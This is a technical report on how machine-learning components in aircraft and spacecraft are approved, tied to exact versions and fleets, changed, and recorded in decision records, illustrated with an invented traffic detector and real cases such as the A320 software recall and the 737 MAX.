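Critics of risk matrices argue that a coloured cell hides the uncertainty in the underlying estimate. In the example, the boundary between serious and high risk lies at *q* = 1 in 60,000. An estimate of 1 in 55,000 would send the decision to the acquisition executive, while 1 in 65,000 would keep it one level lower. No realistic amount of data could distinguish these two values, but a team that is short of time has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

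Teams can also lower a score by dividing the hazard. At *q* = 1 in 1 million, the collision hazard is a serious risk. If engineers split it evenly into 100 hazards, one for each airport, each has a lifetime probability of 0.00006% and becomes a medium risk. The programme manager could then sign all 100 alone, even though the aircraft would be no safer.

The bands are partly arbitrary. According to the NDIA presentation, the remote category covers a thousandfold range, from one in a thousand to one in a million, because a committee had too few levels. The one-in-a-million figure came from work on munitions and had "seemed 'unapproachable'". Such wide bands can put risks in the wrong order. A 0.09% chance of losing a $100 million aircraft has an expected cost of $90,000 but is rated only serious, while a 2% chance of $1 million in damage has an expected cost of $20,000 and is rated high.

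One reply is that the matrix only has to send each decision to the right authority. A crude rule that everyone knows in advance may do this better than a detailed analysis that each programme conducts differently. Under the standard, representative data are also preferred to verbal judgement where they exist, and programmes can adapt the matrix with formal approval. The user representative provides some protection against scores chosen for convenience, but only for risks scored serious or high, so a hazard that a team has scored down to medium never reaches that check.

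*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes assessing risk by the effectiveness of safeguards instead of by probability. The method starts with identifying control actions that could be unsafe and the scenarios in which they would lead to losses. This helps with learned software because engineers can examine a safeguard even when they cannot estimate the chance of an accident. But someone still has to judge how effective the safeguard is, and a team could slant that judgement too.

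A simpler remedy is to estimate a range and escalate according to its upper end. If the evidence for TD-2.3 can only place *q* between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, the acquisition executive should decide. This sends some tolerable risks to a higher authority than necessary, and it gives the programme a reason to collect better data. Summing related hazards before scoring them would deal with the division by airport.

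### Minor and major changes

Civil rules also consider the size of a change. Under EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, the European rules on changes to an approved aircraft design, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on mass, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Every other change is major. The FAA's Part 21 uses almost the same definition.

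A company with a design organisation approval can decide many of these cases itself. Under the British version of the rule, UK CAA's *21.A.263 Privileges*, the company may classify its changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones. EASA (2019) specifies that both privileges must cover the technical area concerned, so a company approved only for cabin interiors could not approve a new version of a traffic detector.

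The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended companies' approval privileges to certain major changes and certain supplemental type certificates, citing good experience and the administrative burden. EASA keeps control mainly through the company's procedures. According to EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, a company needs the agency's approval before it changes its principles for classifying or approving changes.

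EASA's guidance lists conditions that normally make a change major. The most relevant to machine learning are:

- The company uses a method of proof that EASA has not previously accepted for that kind of change.
- The change requires a considerable amount of new evidence.
- The change alters the operating limitations.
- The change affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

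For software at levels A and B, any change to the executable code is major if a failure could have major or worse effects, unless the company has only varied a parameter within a range it had already verified. At level C, a change to the code is major only if it is deep, such as re-engineering for a new processor.

These tests do not fit a retrained model well. Retraining TD-2.3 may alter the detector's response to every image, but a literal reader could call the change minor because TD-2.3 is at level C and its code is unchanged. The exception for verified parameters would not help a level A or B model much either. It suits a single alarm threshold that engineers have tested across its range. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and even 100 parameters with two values each would give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

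Applying the general conditions is more sensible. Under them, the first retraining of TD-2.3 would probably be major, because EASA would not yet have accepted a method for proving such changes and the developer would need a new test campaign. If the new airports lay outside the approved operating limits, that alone would make the retraining major. After several successful retrainings by an accepted method, the company would have a better case for treating another one as minor if it needed only modest new evidence.

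A company that classifies its own changes is tempted to call them minor to save time, much as a military programme that scores its own hazards is tempted to score them low. EASA asks applicants to consult it when in doubt and to record the reasons for each classification. An applicant may also ask EASA to reclassify as minor a change that strictly meets a condition for major, and the agency can then take responsibility for the decision.

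### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has a different test, which depends partly on what the provider planned. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If a different company made the change, that company becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

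For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. For a frozen model such as TD-2.3, the general definition of a substantial modification would apply instead. If the model's first assessment had included yearly retraining with images from new airports and limits on the miss rate in each light condition, retraining within that plan would probably not be substantial. Without such a plan, the same retraining could be substantial if it affected accuracy. EASA's exception for verified parameters is similar but much narrower.

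Planning updates in advance could spare developers repeated assessments of routine changes, but it also gives them a reason to write the first plan as broadly as possible. CERRE, a think tank whose series on the subject has received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, acknowledges that providers have this strategic choice. It wants guidance with examples of changes that would and would not need a new assessment.

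Its hospital example shows a limit of judging each system separately. The provider of a risk-scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. Two other systems, which advise on anaesthesia and warn of deterioration after surgery, use those scores as inputs, so they may now be operating outside the range in which their makers validated them. The same could happen on an aircraft if a retrained detector supplied a separate collision-warning system. An approver would have to ask which other systems use the detector's output, even if the change was small.

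The Act's rule on new assessments does not apply directly to aircraft, because it lies outside the section that Article 108 requires aviation rulemakers to take into account. In May 2026 the EU institutions also agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. For a retrained TD-2.3, the approval route depends on how the change is classified under Part 21.

### Dissent at NASA

Rules that assign decisions by a number or a legal category can place a decision at too low a level, and the people closest to the work may notice first. NASA's project management rules, NPR 7120.5, let a team member who disagrees with a decision either support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. The dissent must concern something important enough to need timely review by higher management, and the dissenter must give sound reasons.

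Suppose a project manager accepts an image classifier for a lunar lander, and an engineer objects that the test images contain too few long shadows. If time permits, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and their recommendations. A representative of each side approves the account, and the affected parties concur.

The account of the disagreement then goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. If the disagreement involves both the managers responsible for cost and schedule and the independent technical authorities, it goes up both chains. In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally, but they must document it afterwards.

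Management records its decision, gives it to the dissenter and the managers who received notice, and keeps it in the project's files. A dissenter who is unhappy with the process or the outcome can appeal level by level, up to the NASA Administrator. The joint account makes it harder for managers to pass on a weakened version of the objection, because the dissenter's side has approved the wording.

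Someone who dissents from a decision gets a hearing but cannot veto it. Before the space shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because foam might break off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin heard them out and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not take their objection further because the crew could have taken refuge on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

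## How is an approval tied to one model version and to particular aircraft or missions?

Whoever signs it, an approval covers one baseline, on a stated list of aircraft or for one mission. Configuration management is the set of procedures that keeps this link accurate while engineers release new versions and mechanics move equipment between aircraft. Aerospace companies used it for parts, wiring and conventional software long before machine learning. For the traffic detector TD-2.3, it would have five steps:

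1. The developer identifies every item that affects the detector's behaviour or the evidence for it, such as the parameter file and the test images. These are the configuration items.
2. The developer gives each item a version number and issues a new one whenever the item changes.
3. The developer freezes a set of versions as a baseline and submits it for approval. "TD-2.3" is the name of one such set.
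4. Anyone who wants to change an item in the baseline submits a change request. Engineers assess its effects, and someone with the right authority approves or rejects it.
5. The developer and the operator keep account of which baseline each aircraft carries.

The European standard EN 9223-101 covers the first step. According to iTeh Standards' *Programme Management*, it leaves the detailed methods to the person responsible for each programme.

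### Data and tools as configuration items

Objective CM-01 of EASA's Issue 02 requires the applicant to apply all the principles of configuration management, including versioning, baselining, change control, reproducibility, problem reporting and archiving, to the component's life-cycle data. In conventional software, the configuration items are mostly documents, code and development tools. Under CM-01, EASA also expects them to include the collected data, the training, validation and test sets used for the frozen model, and all the tools that transformed the data.

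The tools matter because they can turn the same raw images into different training sets. If a script crops each image to its centre and a later version crops less, a team that retrains on the same raw images with the later version will get a different model.

Labels can also change after the tests. Suppose TD-2.3 missed 100 of 10,000 test encounters, and a reviewer then finds that 20 of the missed "aircraft" were birds. Removing them leaves 80 misses in 9,980 encounters, so the miss rate falls from 1% to about 0.8% with no change to the model. Each rate is correct for its version of the test set.

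When developers adapt a model that someone else has trained, as many do, EASA asks for particular attention to the original model's version and documentation. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the aim as tracing a specific model version from raw data through training runs to deployment. Engineers can then look for the cause of an anomaly in the data as well as in the code.

EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators lists configuration control as part of the evidence for AI assurance, alongside robustness testing and performance monitoring. The final Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and the rules that follow NPA 2025-07 may reword or renumber objective CM-01, so a project that relies on it should cite both the issue and the objective number.

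### What identifies the deployed model

The parameter file alone does not determine what the crew sees. The table lists the main items that the developer of TD-2.3 would have to keep fixed. Its entries are invented.

| Item | Entry for TD-2.3 | Effect of an unrecorded change |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | File with its cryptographic hash | A different model under the same name |
| Network description | Layers, operations and their order | The same parameters produce different outputs |
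| Pre-processing | Cropping and scaling code, version 1.8 | The camera image reaches the model in another form |
| Post-processing | Reporting threshold of 0.50 | A higher threshold hides uncertain detections |
| Conversion tool | Version and settings | The tool may merge or reorder calculations |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit integers | Different rounding shifts the scores |
| Target hardware | Processor part number and version of its mathematics library | Timing and rounding may change |
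| Operational design domain | Issue D, with limits on light, haze and distance | The test results may no longer apply |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a standard algorithm computes from a file. A common algorithm, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code. Changing one of a model's millions of parameters gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. A mechanic's loading tool can recompute the hash on the aircraft and compare it with the approved value. EASA does not prescribe hashes in CM-01. Avionics software often carries a simpler check, which detects accidental corruption but offers little protection against tampering because an attacker can design a false file to pass it.

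A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. If someone raises the reporting threshold in a separate settings file, the detector will report fewer aircraft, but the hash of the parameter file will not change. The developer should hash the whole installed package as well as the parameters, and record both hashes in the signed approval.

### How the installed model can differ from the trained one

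Errors can enter when developers convert the trained model for the aircraft. The training software exports a description of the model in an exchange format, and the deployment software reads it. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) notes that this description has little or no information about how the internal calculations take place. The tools may also make small changes, such as reducing the precision of some multiplications to suit an accelerator chip.

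Even the order of additions can change a result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Differences inside a neural network are usually far smaller relative to the output, but TD-2.3 reports an aircraft only when its score reaches 0.50. If a score of 0.501 on the developer's computer becomes 0.499 on the onboard computer, the crew gets no warning.

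Two versions can have the same average miss rate despite such differences. Suppose the trained TD-2.3 model misses 100 of 10,000 test encounters. After conversion, it detects 20 of those 100 but misses 20 others that it detected before. The total is still 100, but the results differ on 40 encounters. The developer has to compare the results encounter by encounter to find these differences.

The draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 aims for "semantics preservation", meaning that the model on the final hardware should compute what the trained model computes. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), engineers build the onboard version from a description of the trained model, then verify that they have replicated the model correctly. The description must be precise enough to encode the mathematical operations accurately. An applicant could also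 reverse-engineer the code of its training software and reproduce its calculations exactly, though this could take a lot of work with a large general-purpose framework.

EASA asks the applicant to list the properties that the conversion must preserve, with the expected tolerances. It expects the applicant to need specific verification methods, such as formal mathematical ones, as well as repeating the tests. The applicant must also test the component on the target hardware, and again inside its subsystem with representative connections to the sensors. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to assess the installed model's fidelity after integration, because they cannot establish it by examining individual software and hardware items.

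### From a software release to a list of aircraft

DO-178C requires a software configuration index, which connects the developer's files to a product. The index identifies the exact files in one release, their source versions and the instructions for building them. For TD-2.3, it would also have to identify the model's parameters, data sets and conversion tools.

The release then receives a software part number. The detector unit that runs it has a hardware part number, shared by all units of the same design, and its own serial number. Maintenance records show which unit is on which aircraft. An effectivity list identifies, by serial number, the aircraft the approval covers. An investigator can trace a missed glider back to the training images if every record in between is correct.

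Suppose the developer later obtains approval for TD-2.4, but only with a newer camera, which is installed on aircraft 1 to 25 but not on 26 to 40. A mechanic replaces a failed unit on aircraft 31 with a spare that contains TD-2.4. The aircraft, the unit and the software are each approved, but nobody has approved this combination. A good loading procedure would require the mechanic to check the camera's part number as well as the software's, and would not allow the installation.

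Small error rates in these records add up across a fleet. If each aircraft's record has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the records for all 40 aircraft are right is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. In a fleet of 6,000, about 30 records would be wrong.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

The recall of Airbus A320-family jets shows how operators find a faulty software version across a large fleet, although it did not involve machine learning. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on, and the aircraft lost only a little height. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA attributes the susceptibility to a software update in one onboard computer. The computer was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), and the software version was L104.

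EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Operators had to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, but could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. Reuters's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cites industry sources as saying that about 6,000 jets were involved, more than half the global fleet. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

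Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) identified the affected aircraft by combinations of modification numbers, because Airbus could not define them by model or serial number alone. For aircraft with the older engine option, these combinations included one of three modifications that installed L104, together with a wing feature. The feature was either sharklets (upturned wingtips) or, on aircraft with the earlier wingtip fences, a setting for the function that reduces loads on the wing. Operators could look for these combinations in each aircraft's modification records.

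The directive applied to all serial numbers of the listed models but divided them into two groups. Aircraft in Group 1 had an affected configuration and needed the repair. The rest were in Group 2, and the directive barred their operators from converting them to a Group 1 configuration. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA counted 2,007 aircraft on the US register, about 550 of them (27%) in Group 1, and estimated three hours of labour for each Group 1 aircraft.

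Even with mature records, the definitions needed several corrections. Airbus had revised its alert twice by 29 November, and the second revision clarified which configurations were affected. EASA's emergency directive (2025) identified the faulty computer only as "ELAC B L104". EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), published in April, added two part numbers, one for units that accept data loading and one for units that do not. It also allowed operators to install later unaffected computers, whereas the emergency directive had accepted only version L103+.

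The FAA's directive defined Group 1 by the first revision of Airbus's alert, while EASA's April proposal used the second. The proposal also cites an Airbus document "dated 02 December 2026", nearly eight months after the proposal was issued. The year should presumably be 2025. EASA has since issued the final directive, AD 2026-0134.

Operators could recover quickly because, on many aircraft, they could reload the previous version. To have the same option, the developer of TD-2.4 would need to keep TD-2.3 approved and compatible with the current hardware. Reverting would also bring back TD-2.3's errors. If TD-2.4 had been trained to recognise more gliders, the operator would have to weigh the new fault against the gliders TD-2.3 would miss.

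### What to prove again after a change

When an applicant wants to use an approved model in a new way, some of the old evidence remains valid. EASA's Issue 02 distinguishes four kinds of change and specifies which learning assurance objectives apply again for each. The table groups the main objectives. "Keep" means the applicant can take credit from the previous project's records.

| Evidence | New installation, such as another airport | New application, such as detecting drones | New development environment | New onboard platform |
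|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Redo, mainly its limits | Redo | Keep | Keep |
| Data collection, labelling and preparation | Redo | Redo | Keep | Keep |
| Model description and training set-up | Keep | Redo | Redo | Keep |
| Training results and tests of the trained model | Redo | Redo | Redo | Keep |
| Conversion and tests of the installed model | Redo, with one exception | Redo | Redo | Redo |
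| Configuration management | Redo | Redo | Redo | Redo |

After changing the onboard processor, the applicant must address all 11 implementation objectives again, but not the first 15 learning objectives. After updating the training software, the applicant must address both sets again, even if the data and the intended function stay the same. In every case, the applicant must also repeat the final checks that the data were appropriate and the verification complete. For a new installation or application, EASA asks for specific attention to change control of the original model.

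A company benefits from "keep" only if it can produce the old evidence. A developer that saved the parameters of TD-2.3 but lost the exact training set would have trouble claiming credit for its data when moving the model to a new processor.

EASA has a separate provision for raising a component's assurance level. If a new safety assessment raises it from level D to level C, the applicant must work out which additional objectives apply. The applicant can use existing records where they are good enough and reverse-engineer some of the missing ones.

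None of the four changes is a simple retraining with more data for the same purpose. Retraining TD-2.3 with images from new airports is closest to a new installation, because the limits of the operational design domain may change and the developer needs new data and tests. EASA introduces this part of the guidance with a note that "modifications to previously developed models is not warranted", so it is unclear whether the agency had retraining in mind. The developer should agree on the list with EASA before starting.

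### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft can carry exactly the software listed in its records and still be unsafe because the safety evidence describes an earlier design. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after one sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the airflow.

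Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres and limited it to moving the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees each time it activated. During development, the company extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents had not been updated to reflect these changes, and that Boeing had not presented MCAS in them as a complete and integrated function. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the increased limit but key certification engineers did not.

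The design depended on one sensor, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond did not adequately account for the many alerts they might face at once. Accurate documents would not have corrected the dependence on one sensor, but the engineers who judged the design's safety would have had a better chance of questioning both problems if they had seen the full design.

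For TD-2.3, the baseline should therefore include the safety assessment and its assumptions, including that the detector only displays traffic and the crew decides what to do. If a later version also recommended a turn, the developer would have to reopen the assessment even if the model's parameters and miss rate were the same. The change request is a good place to catch such a change in function, because it can require the safety engineers' agreement before anyone updates the baseline.

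### One spacecraft, many versions

A spacecraft is often the only one of its kind, so its effectivity list may have a single entry. Its software can still change many times during the mission, and nobody can inspect the vehicle. In April 2023, for example, NASA installed an update with about 180 changes on its Curiosity rover, more than ten years after it landed on Mars.

Mission teams typically test an update on a similar computer on Earth, send it in pieces and check that each piece arrived intact. They can then read back the spacecraft's memory and compare it with the approved copy before commanding the computer to switch versions. Many spacecraft keep an older version in separate memory so the computer can restart with it if the new one fails.

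Restarting with an earlier model version after a fault makes it harder to establish afterwards which version was running. Suppose a team activates version 5 of a rock classifier on day 100 of a mission. A fault on day 112 makes the computer restart with version 4, and the team restores version 5 on day 115. If the classifier sorts 200 images a day, anyone relying on a log of uploads alone would attribute about 600 images to the wrong version. The team needs the time of each activation and restart by the spacecraft's clock. Sending the model's version number down with every result is safer still.

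NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006 after a similar failure to control onboard parameters. The agency's review found that operators had earlier loaded inconsistent values into the spacecraft's two redundant computers. They sent a correction in June 2006, but it went to the wrong memory address. The error disabled the limits on solar panel movement and corrupted the direction the main antenna would point in an emergency. The spacecraft kept working for five months, until a routine command drove a panel against its stop and set off the sequence of events that ended contact. Comparing the whole affected memory area with the approved copy in June could have exposed the misplaced values in time to correct them.

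## What should a decision record contain?

A decision record should explain why the signatory thought the model was safe, since a configuration list shows only which model an aircraft carried on a given day. An investigator who took no part in the decision should be able to read the record years later and work out what the signatory decided, about which version, for which aircraft or mission, on what evidence, by what authority and until when.

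No regulator appears to have published a decision record form for machine-learning components. A project has to assemble one from the documents aerospace already uses for software, certification questions and mission reviews, and add fields for data and training.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

A decision record should contain an identifier and a date so that readers can tell which revision they have. Without them, two engineers could quote different drafts of the same approval. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an order the FAA still lists as active, defines an issue paper's revision by its stage and date and requires staff who answer a later appeal to cite both.

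The record should state the decision in a sentence or two, followed by the alternatives that the approver rejected and the reasons. Suppose the developer of TD-2.3 tried a lower reporting threshold and gave it up because of false alerts. A later team that does not know this may adopt the lower threshold as an easy improvement. In FAA issue papers, by contrast, when one side significantly changes its position, staff keep only the current statement, to avoid confusion, and add a note on where to find the old one. This keeps a working paper short, but an investigator can find the old statement only if someone has kept it.

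If the baseline is missing or vague, a reader could take an approval of "TD-2" to cover TD-2.4. If the effectivity is missing, a mechanic could fit the detector to a forty-first aircraft with a different camera. Separating a model's parameters from its code creates another risk. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, do this for a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. They treat the trained parameters as a "parameter data item", which influences the software's behaviour without changing its executable code. They can then retrain the model without changing the records for the code, but an approval that identified only the code would look the same even if retraining had altered every output.

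The crew uses operating limits to decide when to stop relying on the component. A computer can check the weight estimator's limits. The estimator uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, over about 12 seconds, and each has a lower and an upper bound. When an input falls outside these bounds, the software marks the estimate as invalid. Haze and sun angle are harder to measure on board, so a record for TD-2.3 should also state how the crew will recognise that a limit applies.

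A decision record should state the requirement alongside the evidence, because a test result means little without its target. Valot and colleagues require an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight on independent test data. They also require at least 99% probability that the error over the whole operational design domain lies within 5% of the tested value, which allows an error of up to 3 × 1.05 = 3.15%. A record with only "average error 3%" would omit the confidence level and the version of the test set, which matters because correcting labels can change the result, as it did for TD-2.3.

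A decision record should state its assumptions, which are easy to leave out because everyone on the project shares them. Valot and colleagues, for example, state their assumption that the safety assessment assigns their estimator level C. If it assigned level B, their evidence would no longer be sufficient. On the 737 MAX, engineers relied on certification documents that described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS.

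A decision record should name an owner and a deadline for each condition of approval, or nobody may do the work. It should also include any dissent. Otherwise a disputed approval looks unanimous, and the next approver may not think to check the disputed point.

The record should also name the signatory, their office and the source of their authority to sign. The FAA requires only the office title on an issue paper's signature line and excludes the name. The title shows which office decided, but an investigator would need staffing records to find out who held it that day. Without the source of authority, a reader can't tell whether a programme manager accepted a risk that only a more senior official had the authority to accept.

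An expiry date or review trigger prevents an approval from staying in force after its evidence is out of date. Links to earlier and later decisions show whether the approval still stands.

### Existing documents compared

Under DO-178C, the applicant describes its software work to the regulator in a software accomplishment summary. StrictDoc's *Software Accomplishment Summary*, an open template, has twelve headings, from the system overview to the compliance statement.

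The FAA's issue paper has 21 numbered fields, and the main fields in EASA's Certification Review Item are similar. Neither document covers every decision in a project. For example, when a method of proof follows existing FAA guidance, the project manager records it in a compliance checklist, so an investigator would have to read the checklist too.

Officials sign a decision memorandum at NASA's key decision points. NASA (2024) issued the current wording as an interim directive set to expire on 9 December 2025, so a project should confirm which version applies before citing it. ECSS-M-ST-10-01C governs reviews in European space projects. Reviewers raise numbered "review item discrepancies", the supplier answers them, and the review team reports to the authority that decides.

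| Field | Accomplishment summary | FAA issue paper | NASA decision memorandum | ECSS review record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, date | Version-controlled document | Item number, stage, date | No set format in the directive | Review and discrepancy numbers |
| Decision | Applicant's compliance statement | Conclusion | Whether and how to proceed | Authority's decision |
| Rejected alternatives | No | Current positions only | No | Only if a discrepancy raises them |
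| Baseline | Software identification | Project and model | Project plan, cost and schedule | Documents under review |
| Effectivity | No serial numbers | Model, no serial numbers | Programme or project | Project or item |
| Operating limits | Those due to open problems | If part of the conclusion | Management limits | If part of the decision |
| Requirement | Certification considerations | Regulations and policy | Criteria for the decision point | Review objectives |
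| Evidence | List of life-cycle data | References in the background | Supporting data | Data package |
| Assumptions | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field |
| Conditions | Mitigation of open problems | Final requirements | Actions | Actions from discrepancies |
| Dissent | No | Both sides' positions | Separate dissent file | Unresolved discrepancies |
| Signatory | Applicant | Office title | All parties with supporting roles | Deciding authority |
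| Expiry or review | No | Can reopen | Amendment after a significant departure | Next review |
| Links | Change history | Note on superseded positions | Attached to the project plan | Actions from earlier reviews |

The accomplishment summary covers known defects most thoroughly. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its engineers, lists what the applicant must provide for each open problem: a description, any functional limitations and operational restrictions, possible effects on safety, the reason for leaving the problem open, and any mitigation. If TD-2.3 has a known weakness in low sun, the developer could describe it as an open problem.

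An issue paper preserves more of the argument, because staff usually copy the applicant's written position word for word. A status of "closed" means that the FAA and the applicant have agreed on what the applicant must do, or that the FAA has reached its own final conclusion. The applicant may not yet have complied, so a reader who finds a closed paper on TD-2.3 still has to look for proof of compliance.

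NASA's memorandum best sets out how much freedom managers have after the decision. It must describe the limits they will work within and how far they may change plans without further approval. If any signatory considers a departure from the agreed terms significant, the memorandum needs an amendment. A similar clause for a detector could state which changes the developer may make without seeking approval.

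The proposed fields for rejected alternatives, a separate list of assumptions, and effectivity by serial number are inferred from past failures, and these documents do not require them. The older forms also omit versions of training and test data, but EASA's objective CM-01 already puts those under configuration management.

### A complete record for TD-2.3

The following record is invented. It is written as a civil approval for the operator's 40 aircraft, with a supplemental type certificate as the legal instrument.

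| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and date | DR-0147, revision 2, 14 September 2026 |
| Decision | Approve TD-2.3 as an advisory traffic display at level C. The crew decides on every manoeuvre. |
| Rejected alternatives | Reporting threshold of 0.40: 60 misses in the test set instead of 100, but four times as many false alerts. Ban on use in low sun: crews would lose the display when their own view is worst. |
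| Baseline | Software part number TD-SW-230; configuration index CI-230, issue 4; hashes of the parameter file and the installed package in Annex A; detector unit TDU-7; camera CAM-1 |
| Effectivity | Aircraft 1 to 40, by manufacturer's serial number in Annex B |
| Operating limits | Operational design domain, Issue D: daylight, visibility of at least 8 km, other aircraft within 3 km. Crews check visibility in the weather report. |
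| Requirement | Special condition SC-12: miss no more than 1.5% of encounters within the operational design domain |
| Evidence | Test report TR-88, issue 3, on test set TST-09, version 2: 45 misses in 9,000 encounters in good light and 55 in 1,000 in low sun. Training set TRN-14, version 6. Safety assessment SA-31, issue 5. Flight test report FT-12, issue 1. |
| Assumptions | At most 10% of encounters face a low sun. Crews keep a lookout whether or not the display shows traffic. |
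| Conditions | 1. The operator trains each crew on the low-sun weakness before first use. 2. The developer tests 3,000 more low-sun encounters by 31 March 2027. |
| Dissent | A flight-test engineer considers 1,000 low-sun encounters from two airports too few (statement DS-03). Response: approval stands, with condition 2 added. |
| Signatory and authority | J. Martin, certification manager at the aviation authority, under Part 21, Subpart E, and delegation letter D-19. The head of the design organisation signed the compliance statement, CS-44. |
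| Expiry or review | No fixed expiry. Review if low-sun encounters exceed 15% in any quarter, if condition 2 is late, or if anyone proposes a change to the baseline. |
| Links | Replaces revision 1, which lacked condition 2. Earlier approval: DR-0093, for TD-2.2. Method of proof: review item CRI-07. Later decisions: none. |

The record contains enough detail for a reader to test the reasoning. The measured low-sun miss rate is 5.5%, but with only 1,000 encounters the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 7%. Adding 3,000 encounters would make the sample four times as large and roughly halve that range, so condition 2 directly addresses the engineer's objection.

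The review trigger gives the operator some warning before the average miss rate reaches the 1.5% limit, provided that someone counts the low-sun encounters. If 15% of encounters faced a low sun, the average miss rate would be 0.85 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 5.5% = 1.25%. It would reach the limit at 20%. The move to winter routes described earlier would break the assumption at once, and the operator could see this before changing the schedule.

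### Tracing from an aircraft and from a data set

Suppose aircraft 17 fails to warn its crew of a glider. An investigator could work back to the approval in four steps:

1. The maintenance record shows that detector unit 0058, with software TD-SW-230, was on the aircraft that day.
2. The investigator recomputes the hash of the software on the unit and compares it with Annex A.
3. A search for the part number finds DR-0147. Annex B includes aircraft 17, and the camera matches the approved part.
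4. The record leads to the test report, the safety assessment and the exact training set.

The FAA already requires part of such a trail when an aircraft does not literally meet a rule but has other features that make it equally safe. The agency explains these features in a memorandum and lists the memorandum's number on the data sheet for the aircraft type or in the limitations of the supplemental certificate, so anyone holding the certificate can find the reasoning.

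Suppose a reviewer discovers in 2027 that a batch of images in TRN-14 has gliders labelled as birds. The developer has to search in the other direction, starting with every version of every data set that contains the batch. The search leads to TD-2.3 and to TD-2.4, which the developer trained on a later version of the same set. By then, 25 aircraft carry TD-2.4, the other 15 carry TD-2.3, and three spare units with TD-2.3 are in a storeroom.

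The developer needs both the list of aircraft that may carry each version and the records of where each unit is. A search for approvals of TD-2.3 would find DR-0147 and its list of 40 aircraft, but the maintenance records would show TD-2.3 on only 15 of them. The developer might wrongly clear the other 25. A search by aircraft would miss the three spares, and a mechanic could install one of them the next day.

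The developer also has to check whether the same labelling error affected the test set. If TST-09 contained 50 gliders labelled as birds, and TD-2.3 ignored 40 of them, the test would have counted those 40 failures as correct. The corrected result would be 140 misses in 10,050 encounters, or about 1.4%. That is still within the 1.5% limit, but with much less margin than the signatory saw.

DO-178C made trace data a separate item that the applicant must keep, linking requirements, code, tests and results in both directions. The required links do not extend to training images or aircraft serial numbers. Ordinary machine-learning tools can record which data went into each training run, and airlines already track units by serial number, so most of the work is connecting these systems through the software part number.

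### Do records become paperwork?

Critics of formal records argue that people often write them after making the decision, to justify it. The best-known evidence comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006, which killed 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to show that engineers had identified its hazards and dealt with them. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, and they left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved. The safety case passed through several organisations and still gave false reassurance.

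A genuine decision record may contain very little. NASA's *Program Decision Memorandum* (2018) covers whether to continue a programme of Earth science missions. Its summary records that a council heard the independent review board's findings and the programme's responses, but lists none of them. The decision takes one sentence, and the entry under "Actions" is "None". This may be adequate for a routine continuation with fuller files elsewhere, but a similar record approving a flight-critical model would fail the investigator's test on version and evidence.

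Participants who initial an FAA issue paper during coordination confirm only that they understand its statements, agree on which offices should take part and consider it an accurate account of progress. The initials do not indicate agreement with the paper's conclusion, though a reader could mistake them for it.

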